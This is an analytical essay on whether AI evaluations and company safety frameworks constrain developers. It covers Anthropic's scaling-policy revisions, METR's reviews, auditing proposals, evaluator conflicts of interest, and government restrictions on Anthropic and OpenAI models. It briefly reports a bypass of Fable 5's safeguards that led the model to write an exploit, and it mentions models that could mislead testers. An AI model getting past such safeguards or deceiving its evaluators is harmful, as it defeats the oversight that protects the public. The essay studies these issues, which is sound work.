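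The Risk Reports are a real addition because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and because Anthropic must explain in them why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies are just as dangerous, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust chooses some of the directors and is meant to be independent of shareholders.

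Anthropic's Roadmap is harder to assess. One goal was for the company to find more serious ways around its biological and chemical filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic marked this goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal, made the comparison and judged the result itself.

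Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. When they do, the reviewer sees a nearly complete report, has 30 days to comment, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

### Later versions

Anthropic issued four more versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between version 3.0 and July, and 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. In April it clarified that it could still pause in any circumstances. It also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted something. But the complete report now has to reach only 200 employees, and other regular-clearance staff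 get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cites its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information. The change still weakens a safeguard, because version 3.0 relied on employees to notice if the public report left out too much.

The threshold for AI research also changed twice. In February it was the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July, it required progress that was twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly caused by AI, and likely to accelerate further. AI that only kept progress steady as other sources of progress ran out would not cross the threshold. This exclusion is arguably reasonable, since Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration. But the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory, so Anthropic was changing the conditions for its own scrutiny.

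*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on any current one. The day before, Anthropic had said in its documentation for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true. But compulsory review depends on having a highly capable model, so on a strict reading Anthropic could meet the threshold without having to undergo a review.

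### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Its other reason is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one could have required enormously expensive safeguards or a pause.

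Oliver Habryka thinks Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but he also says the company broke a promise and should face consequences. By his account, Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Ulysses had himself bound to the mast to resist the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the company's models from state-backed hackers.

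Mowshowitz makes the same charge and cites an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Mowshowitz sees this as part of a pattern, since many people had earlier come away from conversations with Anthropic believing that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did.

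Hubinger responds that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic in 2023, says he always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He notes that his writing on if-then commitments discussed escape clauses, and Habryka accepts that Karnofsky has been consistent. Karnofsky also says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made important decisions because of those promises.

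Anthropic had reserved the power to revise the document, as its defenders say, but people don't usually describe a plan they can change at will as tying oneself to a mast. If Habryka's account is accurate, employees made the commitment sound much firmer than it was, and the company benefited. Outsiders can't check most of the conversations he describes, though Hubinger's side of the 2023 exchange is public. The charge of a broken promise seems largely fair given the impression Anthropic created, though the text of the document supports it less.

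Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping the promise but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could otherwise have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exit, which would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Dropping the promise openly, with new reporting to compensate, seemed better to them than either. They had already thought the company unlikely to pause. They worry that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments without the reporting, and they fault Anthropic for not offering more that it could do alone, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

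This matters for evaluation-centered governance even if nobody broke a promise. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could sustain and removed the commitment that might have ruined it, before the condition that would trigger that commitment was met. One company's example doesn't establish a general rule, but other companies face the same competitors. Karnofsky himself says that society can't leave these decisions to the companies. The two sides are closer on this point than their quarrel suggests, since both now expect that a company will need more than its own resolve to keep a burdensome rule.

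*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Mowshowitz had said in the spring that a long and significantly costly pause would prove him wrong, and that he would admit it publicly. It is too early to say whether this pause qualifies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, so the pause is better evidence that Anthropic will hold back by choice than that it will obey a rule that has become expensive.

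### A survey of 16 colleagues

The incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold also affects how well a company tests. Anthropic's old policy required it to publish a written case about misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It also published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

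According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

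Five people gave a less skeptical answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether a higher safety level applied.

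METR had no reason to think anyone had strongly pressured the five. It expected Anthropic to correct the count and rated the follow-up messages as a minor issue. The coarse answers were a bigger problem, because 15 people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have ticked "unlikely". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone. But it agreed because its own evaluations supported the conclusion and, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field of research.

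In its replication, METR checked the same claim using other evidence and found that Anthropic had reached a sound conclusion by an unsound method. But the review took about nine weeks, and Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, before METR published the review.

The survey's flaws all favored the result that was convenient for Anthropic. That doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose that wrongly declaring a threshold crossed would cost a company ten times as much as wrongly staying silent. To minimize its expected cost, it should declare only when the probability p of having crossed satisfies

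p > 10 / (10 + 1),

or about 91%. If the costs to the public are the other way around, the public would want a declaration at about 9%. For any probability in between, the company and the public want opposite answers from the same evidence, and in the grey zone most of the evidence falls in between. Version 3.0 reduces this conflict by making a declaration cheaper, which is a genuine point in its favor. It does so by making the declaration less consequential.

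In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned. Anthropic disclosed these failures itself and considered their effect on safety minimal. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse, and dropped the sixfold figure, arguing that nobody could yet calculate such buffers confidently. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes also show how easily a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

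### What readers get to see

Most of the public evidence comes from developers. A study of 75 system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, mapped 519 evaluations and found that 68% were internal. Outsiders ran at most 166, or about two per card. The study also found that outside evaluation was thin and depended on narrow funding. Internal tests can be good, and often only the developer has the access to run them properly. But relying on them means trusting the developer's selection of evidence as well as its results.

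Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows why selection matters. The public version put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

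The public statement was literally consistent with that figure but much more reassuring, and Anthropic's early warning applied at a factor of two. Outside testing could not have exposed the difference, because the missing information was about the company's own uncertainty. Someone had to read both the public and private versions. In this case Anthropic let METR read the private one and publish the comparison, so defenders can cite the episode as an example of the system working.

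They can also cite other parts of the same report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of it, notes that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its safety classifiers that it had previously missed. As a result, Anthropic judged the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had before. It also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A company interested only in its image would have been tempted to leave the gap out. Still, the disclosure didn't require Anthropic to withdraw a product, and every rating remained at "low" or below.

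### What an audit would add

An auditor can find errors without checking everything. Suppose a developer makes 100 factual claims in a safety report and five are materially wrong. An auditor who picks 20 claims at random and checks them against internal records has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the developer picks the 20, the chance may be zero. So letting auditors choose what to examine can help more than giving them a larger team.

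*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes giving outsiders that kind of power. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep but secure access to confidential information. The paper's argument is that publishing more documents can't replace this, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret and most readers couldn't interpret those details anyway.

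Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access, much as outside testers already do. At higher levels, they see more of the company and take less on trust. At the fourth, verification is continuous and meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, which would make it strong enough to support an international treaty. The methods for the highest levels are not ready. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

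The levels are useful because "independently tested" can now describe a wide range of assessments, and readers might imagine one much more independent than it was. For Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to the model, with its reasoning visible, for ten business days and ran a small number of tests itself.

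Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps, and six companies are to hire outside auditors under it by the end of December. Cotra's objection to auditing against standards still applies, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed a procedure without knowing whether the procedure makes anyone safer. But an auditor doesn't need a settled standard to check whether what a company says publicly matches what it says internally.

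### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

Outside evaluators need a developer's consent to see a model before release, and a developer can decline to invite them again. An evaluator who expects a harsh report to reduce their access may soften it without being asked. Such a report could further limit evaluators who, as Charnock and colleagues found, often get too little access and time.

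METR deals with part of the problem by refusing payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic supplied free tokens for METR's October assessment of the company, and METR used them mostly to analyze data. Free use is a much smaller inducement than a fee, since METR can't pay salaries with it. Access is a larger inducement, because an organization whose purpose is to report on frontier models has little to report without it.

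The contracts have also given developers some control over what METR publishes. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the February Risk Report, though it made no redactions. It had the same power over the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Again it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For Mythos 5.2, METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

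The terms for the larger assessment in November were better in one way. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. That is how the public knows about the heavy redactions. Such a notice tells readers that the account is incomplete, though they still can't check the reasoning.

A reviewer can also work with more than one company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside those companies. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four had withheld further information important to its conclusions. An evaluator that works with four developers depends less on any one of them, though all four could prefer a more lenient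 evaluator.

In September 2026 a dispute arose over personal ties between evaluators and people at the companies they evaluate. An evaluator who refuses a company's money can still find it awkward to publish something that could damage a friend's employer. These ties are also hard for readers to notice, because technical reports don't usually disclose friendships.

Anthropic's policy on compulsory reviews bars reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. It defines such relationships as family, romance or a shared home, which leaves out ordinary friendship. A reviewer's income and reputation also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. An evaluation group that tests only frontier models might have trouble meeting that condition, even if it takes no fees.

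The usual reply is that the field is too small to avoid such ties. The people who know how a frontier model can mislead its testers have mostly worked at the same few companies and nonprofits. Karnofsky, who worked with METR's predecessor before he joined Anthropic, is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. If one in five qualified people has a disqualifying tie to a given company, and the ties are independent, a random team of ten has about an 11% chance of including no one with such a tie. A strict rule against such ties could therefore exclude the people most likely to notice a flawed test.

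The reply justifies tolerating some ties, but not leaving them undisclosed. An evaluator can publish its staff's relationships with a company, keep staff with the closest ties off the relevant team, and ask someone from outside the field to check the wording of its conclusions. Accounting has similar problems, which US law partly addresses by barring a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. Rules like this become easier to follow as a profession grows, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want more auditors.

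METR's record so far gives defenders some support. In May it published a review that called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in August Anthropic gave it much deeper access than before. Anthropic probably would not have done so if it penalized criticism heavily. But METR agreed with Anthropic in both May and November that the risk was low. No evaluator with this kind of access has yet told the public that a flagship model is too dangerous to release, so nobody knows what would happen if one did.

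### Findings that cost something

Critics should trust a developer more if it publishes a result that seriously hurts its own interests and that outsiders would probably never have discovered. Anthropic's disclosure of the classifier gap is a modest example. A stronger example would be a company delaying its most valuable model for months because of an internal test, publishing the test, and keeping to the delay after a competitor released something similar.

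Defenders should trust developers less if an auditor with full access contradicts a developer on a matter of substance, for instance by finding that it left a dangerous-capability test out of its public report because it disliked the result. A discrepancy as small as "less than two" versus 1.97 would not count. Several substantive contradictions at different companies would show that public reports can't support decisions about safeguards unless they are audited.

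A series of clean audits would also be informative, provided the auditors chose what to examine. If 30 independent audits found no material omission, critics could still argue, by the rule of three, that up to one report in ten might contain one. But most critics would have to stop assuming that omissions are routine.

Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. The company has told investors that it met its threshold for AI research, but its policy may still allow it to argue that no current model did. If it submits the whole report to outside reviewers anyway and lets them publish their findings, it will accept more scrutiny than a strict reading of its rules requires. If it uses the wording to avoid a review, critics will have a clearer example than the 2023 promise, because this time the condition will have been met before the company decided what it meant.

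## Whether test results ever constrain a developer

Even when a developer honestly reports an alarming test result, the report protects people only if someone acts on it. Critics suspect that developers would have made most of the same safety decisions whatever the tests had shown. Defenders can name safeguards and restricted releases that seem to have resulted directly from tests. Settling the disagreement requires knowing what a developer would have done if the results had been different, and outsiders almost never have that information.

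### What makes a result binding

An evaluation is binding if a different result would have led to a different decision. Suppose a company finds that its new model can plan a cyberattack, then releases the model with an extra filter. The evaluation was binding if the company would have left the filter out after a reassuring result, but not if it would have added the filter anyway because the engineers had already scheduled it or a large customer had demanded it.

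Binding results differ in how much they cost the developer:

1. The developer adds a safeguard and releases the model.
2. It restricts the release to certain customers or uses.
3. It delays the release.
4. It stops developing the model.

The order is approximate, since a two-day delay can burden a developer less than a filter that annoys customers for a year. A critic can accept that tests lead to low-burden safeguards and still doubt that they would ever lead to a long delay.

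Testing can also change behavior when no result is binding. A restaurant owner who expects an inspector may clean the kitchen beforehand, so the inspector finds nothing wrong. Counting only closures would therefore badly underestimate the effect of inspections. Company frameworks may work similarly. But the owner cleans only if a bad report would have consequences, so critics can reasonably ask to see occasional cases in which test results constrained a developer.

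### Why the alternative is hard to see

A developer makes one release decision about a model, with one set of test results. Outsiders can't observe what the developer would have decided if the results had been different, so they need indirect evidence. The best evidence is probably a pair of similar models that got different results under the same rules. A precise written rule also helps, because anyone can read what the developer would have had to do at a higher score.

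Most written rules are too vague to constrain a developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve developers' policies and gave them a median score of about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would have scored 54%. The policies were so vague that the reviewers found it difficult to predict companies' decisions or tell whether companies had kept their commitments. Several developers have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still says these have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

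A developer's explanation of its decision about a model is useful but hard to check. A company can look responsible by crediting a test when it restricts a model, or point to reassuring results when it releases one. Either way, the decision appears to be based on the tests, even if executives had made it beforehand.

### 154 findings with no documented response

The broadest evidence on this question comes from a Belfer Center study that Casper and three co-authors published on November 18, 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Most did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.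 Of those, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

They then searched for company responses. They counted only specific mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. For 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%), the researchers found no response that was both specific and proportionate. They also looked for effects on public policy and found some for 40 of the 211 adverse findings. Only one of those cases involved binding action, where "binding" apparently has its ordinary meaning of obligatory rather than the counterfactual meaning used here.

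One reading is that companies mostly ignore what outsiders find. Another is that they fix problems without saying so. If f is the share of findings that companies fix, and a is the share of fixes that they publicly attribute, the study measured only the product:

f × a = 25/179 ≈ 14%.

Very different companies could produce that number.

| Share of fixes publicly attributed (a) | Share of findings fixed (f) |
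|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 14% | 100% |

Companies have some good reasons not to describe their fixes. A detailed account can help attackers find the next weakness, and the company may replace the model before anyone writes one. Companies can also acknowledge outside work in terms too general for the study to count. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic thanks outside testers, including government organizations, and says that it incorporated their results into its overall risk assessment, but that sentence doesn't identify any new safeguard those results may have led to.

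Still, some of the 154 findings probably led to no fix. If companies had fixed everything, they would probably have credited more than one fix in seven, since they publish safety documents hundreds of pages long and a repaired flaw is good news for them. A company may have had a defensible reason for not fixing a flaw, such as having already retired the model.

The study is weaker evidence about whether test results constrain developers. A company might have made some of the 25 documented changes anyway. The sample also leaves out the findings most likely to affect a release, those that testers deliver privately while the company is still deciding. Companies' own tests are missing too, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that these make up most of the evaluations in system cards. So critics can cite the study to show that outsiders usually can't trace a company's response to test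 results, but not to show that the results have no effect.

Retesting would help distinguish between the two readings. Suppose evaluators picked 20 of the 154 findings at random, tested the developers' current models, and found that 15 of the problems were gone. They could then estimate that between about half and nine tenths of all 154 were gone. They would still need a comparison group, because some problems disappear when a developer trains a new model for other reasons. Evaluators could create one by telling developers about some minor findings a few months later than others, and checking whether the problems reported earlier disappeared sooner.

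*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) proposes making this kind of check routine. A company would have to document what it did about a finding and why, and submit this to both the outside verifier and the body that oversees the verifier. The verifier would then retest the system and check whether the fix had caused related problems. The company and the overseer would see the full findings, while others would get less detail.

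*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) puts more emphasis on publication. It recommends that evaluators working inside companies publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that developers be unable to block their findings. The detail matters because readers who see only a recommendation and a company's reply can't easily judge whether the reply deals with the problem. But detailed reports take more work and may expose vulnerabilities. Both proposals would show what a company did after a finding, but not what it would have done otherwise.

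### The safeguards of May 2025

Defenders can point to a clear case in which testing led to a safeguard. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level-three protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its policy required these protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. The inconclusive result for Opus 4 was therefore enough to require them.

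Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the higher standard, and released it with the baseline protections. This allows a rare comparison, because the two models got different results under the same policy and Anthropic gave them different safeguards.

This is good evidence that the result constrained Anthropic, but not proof, because the ASL-3 protections had also become ready between the two releases. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing them for future models, although Sonnet 3.7 did not require them. By Opus 4 they were relatively easy to switch on, and Anthropic might have done so even after a somewhat more reassuring test, since its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

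The protections were substantial. Classifiers monitored what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which works because the weights take up so much space. A thief copying a two-terabyte file at one gigabit per second would need about four and a half hours, for example, but at one megabit per second the same theft would take about six months, leaving far more time to notice it. (These speeds are only illustrative, and Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary.)

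Karnofsky credits the policy with a defense against jailbreaks that needed help from many departments with other priorities. The policy gave them a shared requirement. In February 2026, Anthropic also credited the policy with stronger safeguards, and said that some other companies had since introduced classifiers for biological weapons. Both are interested parties judging their own work. But the claim is plausible, because such filters use computing power and block some harmless requests, so a company has reason to delay them unless something forces it to act.

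Most of the effect seems to have come before the test, as with the restaurant owner. The prospect of a bad result led Anthropic to build the safeguards, and the inconclusive result then led it to use them. This is a success for evaluation-centered governance, though of the least demanding grade, and it doesn't show that a result could have stopped the launch, because the safeguards were ready by then.

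### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a much more expensive decision in April 2026. Early signs of unusual ability during the training of Claude Mythos Preview had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use a model widely. After internal use began on February 24, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

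On April 7, Anthropic announced that "based on these findings" it would give the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. This was the first time it had published a system card for a model without making that model generally available. The test results probably did constrain Anthropic here, since it had a valuable product and chose not to sell it widely. The company says the model's cyber capabilities were "largely" the reason, so there may have been others.

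Critics can find support in a footnote, where Anthropic says that the decision to restrict the release did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy assessment in the system card covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk in those areas remained low. The assessment did not cover hacking ability, which was the reason for the restriction. Anthropic therefore changed its decision because of a test result, though no if-then commitment required it to do so.

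In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong post, one reader objects to treating the footnote as proof that the policy had failed to control the release, and argues instead that the danger was of a different kind. That seems right, but it offers little comfort to anyone who wants thresholds to constrain developers. Anthropic responded well to a danger its policy did not require it to address, so the public was relying on the company's judgment.

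Another dispute concerns a procedure that the policy did require. If Anthropic deployed a significantly more capable model, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* cites the company's own announcements as evidence that some partners had access well before April 7. Anthropic might reply that this early access was too narrow to count as public deployment. The post calls this distinction unprincipled, since Anthropic treats other deployments short of general availability as public. The disagreement is about when the discussion was due, not whether it eventually appeared, but a rule is hard to enforce when it is unclear what triggers it.

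The restriction lasted in its original form for nine weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has classifiers that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that it therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these defenses, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

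For most customers, the April decision amounted to a delay of about two months followed by an added safeguard. It did not stop development, and Anthropic said in April that it was already working on the next generation of models.

Fable 5 also shows how hard it is to isolate a developer's motive. Its new classifiers block help with building frontier AI systems because Anthropic worries about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. But the classifiers also hinder Anthropic's competitors, and nobody outside the company can say how much safety and competition each influenced the decision.

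### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

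A test did precede the order, but it tested Fable 5's safeguards rather than its underlying ability. By Anthropic's account, the finding was minor. The company gave the same problems to weaker models, and many of them found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

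Anthropic had a strong incentive to make the finding sound minor, and the government has not published its own analysis. But the comparison with other models is specific enough that other researchers could try to disprove it.

The models came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

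This episode is an unusually well-documented example of what the Belfer Center researchers were looking for. Anthropic named the finding, described the fix, reported how well it worked, and had the government's testing center, CAISI, check it. But the study would apparently not have counted Amazon's report, because it did not come from a government institute, a university or an evaluation organization. Anthropic gave this full account only after a government order had taken its best product off the market.

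Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. If that is true, such a rule would not make evaluations binding in any useful sense, because every model would fail and recalls would depend on whose failures the government learned about. A good rule has to account for how serious a result is. In June, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them.

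### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch.

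The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements and notes a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". The restriction had lasted 12 days. OpenAI complied, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default.

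The government certainly affected this release, but it is much less clear that a test did. The public record contains no failed test, crossed threshold or dangerous finding behind the request. Officials may have seen something alarming in the preview, or they may have wanted more time to examine any model this capable. In the second case, the reason for the restriction would have been the model's general capability rather than a particular test result.

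### Test results, secret intelligence or politics

Observers disagreed about why the government acted. The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, presents the controls on Anthropic as a response to a demonstration that users could get around its models' safeguards, and stresses that the controls kept the models away from China. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the models had not seriously frightened officials. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over safeguards on military use of its models, and had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk".

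The known facts point in different directions.

| Observation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The order came soon after officials learned of Amazon's report | The finding mattered |
| Weaker models on the market could do the same thing | Something besides the finding mattered |
| The controls ended after Anthropic blocked the technique | The finding mattered |
| The government was already fighting Anthropic | Politics may have mattered |
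| The government also asked OpenAI to limit its model | The feud was not the whole explanation |

The reported bypass probably explains why the government issued its order on June 12, but it doesn't explain the severity of the response very well. Officials could have asked Anthropic to fix the problem. Instead, they chose to cut off foreign users at once without giving a detailed reason. Politics may account for part of that, and inexperience for more. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a failure to prepare or to hire experts. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quotes.

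The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence against the idea that it was only punishing an enemy when it acted against Anthropic, though Anthropic received an order after its launch and OpenAI received a request before its own. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, which gave it good reason to agree to almost anything. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

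Secret intelligence is the hardest explanation to assess. The government may have known, for instance, that foreign hackers were trying to use Fable 5, which would have made a minor bypass look more serious. No public evidence supports this, but little would be public if it were true. In August, a group of senators asked the administration which standards it used to decide that a model was dangerous enough to restrict, and what legal authority it was acting under. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requests an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that two months later the administration had still not released its testing framework.

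The events of June offer defenders some encouragement because they showed that a government can take a leading model off the market within hours, which critics of voluntary policies had good reason to doubt. But for evaluation-centered governance to work, developers also have to be able to predict which results will lead to which restrictions. Otherwise, they can't prepare the right safeguards. They might even learn to avoid outside testing if a minor finding by a business partner can cost them 19 days of sales.

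### Decisions written down before the test

Before a major evaluation, a developer could write down what it plans to do after each possible result and give a sealed copy to an outside evaluator, who would publish it after the release. Outsiders could then see what the developer had planned to do if the result had been different. If the plan listed the same decision for every result, everyone would know that the test was not binding. If the developer had planned to delay the release by three months after a bad result, and then got a bad result and waited three months, critics would have the evidence they have been asking for that a test result constrained a developer.

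A developer might write a strict plan that it never expected to use, so until a bad result arrived, the plan would provide little evidence of how the developer would respond to one. A developer that got 20 good results in a row would not have shown that it could follow through on a bad one.

Critics would be most persuaded by a delay that cost the developer a lot of money, followed from a published result, and continued after a competitor released a similar model. Anthropic's pause in general releases in November could become such a case if the company publishes the results behind it and the pause is long. The Mythos Preview restriction should already persuade critics that a test can keep a valuable product off the general market for two months, though not that a written commitment can, since none applied.

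Defenders should change their minds if a developer acknowledged that a model had crossed a threshold and then released it without the promised safeguard. They should be nearly as worried if the developer weakened the promise shortly before the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause before the condition for pausing was met, so the removal is a warning but not yet an example of either case. One company breaking a commitment would not show that all such commitments are worthless, but several broken commitments would leave defenders relying on the law.

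As for governments, the most informative event would be a similar finding about a model from a company on good terms with the administration. If officials imposed similar restrictions and published their reasons, the June withdrawal would look like a clumsy first attempt to act on evidence. If they did nothing, the political explanation would become much more likely.

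## Which alternatives governments would adopt

A person can accept most criticisms of testing and still support evaluation-centered governance. Even if tests miss dangerous abilities, warnings come late and companies rewrite their own rules, it is still the best policy available if governments won't adopt any alternative. This argument is the fifth premise of the defenders' case. Critics who reject it think governments would have adopted something stronger if more people had asked, or might still do so.

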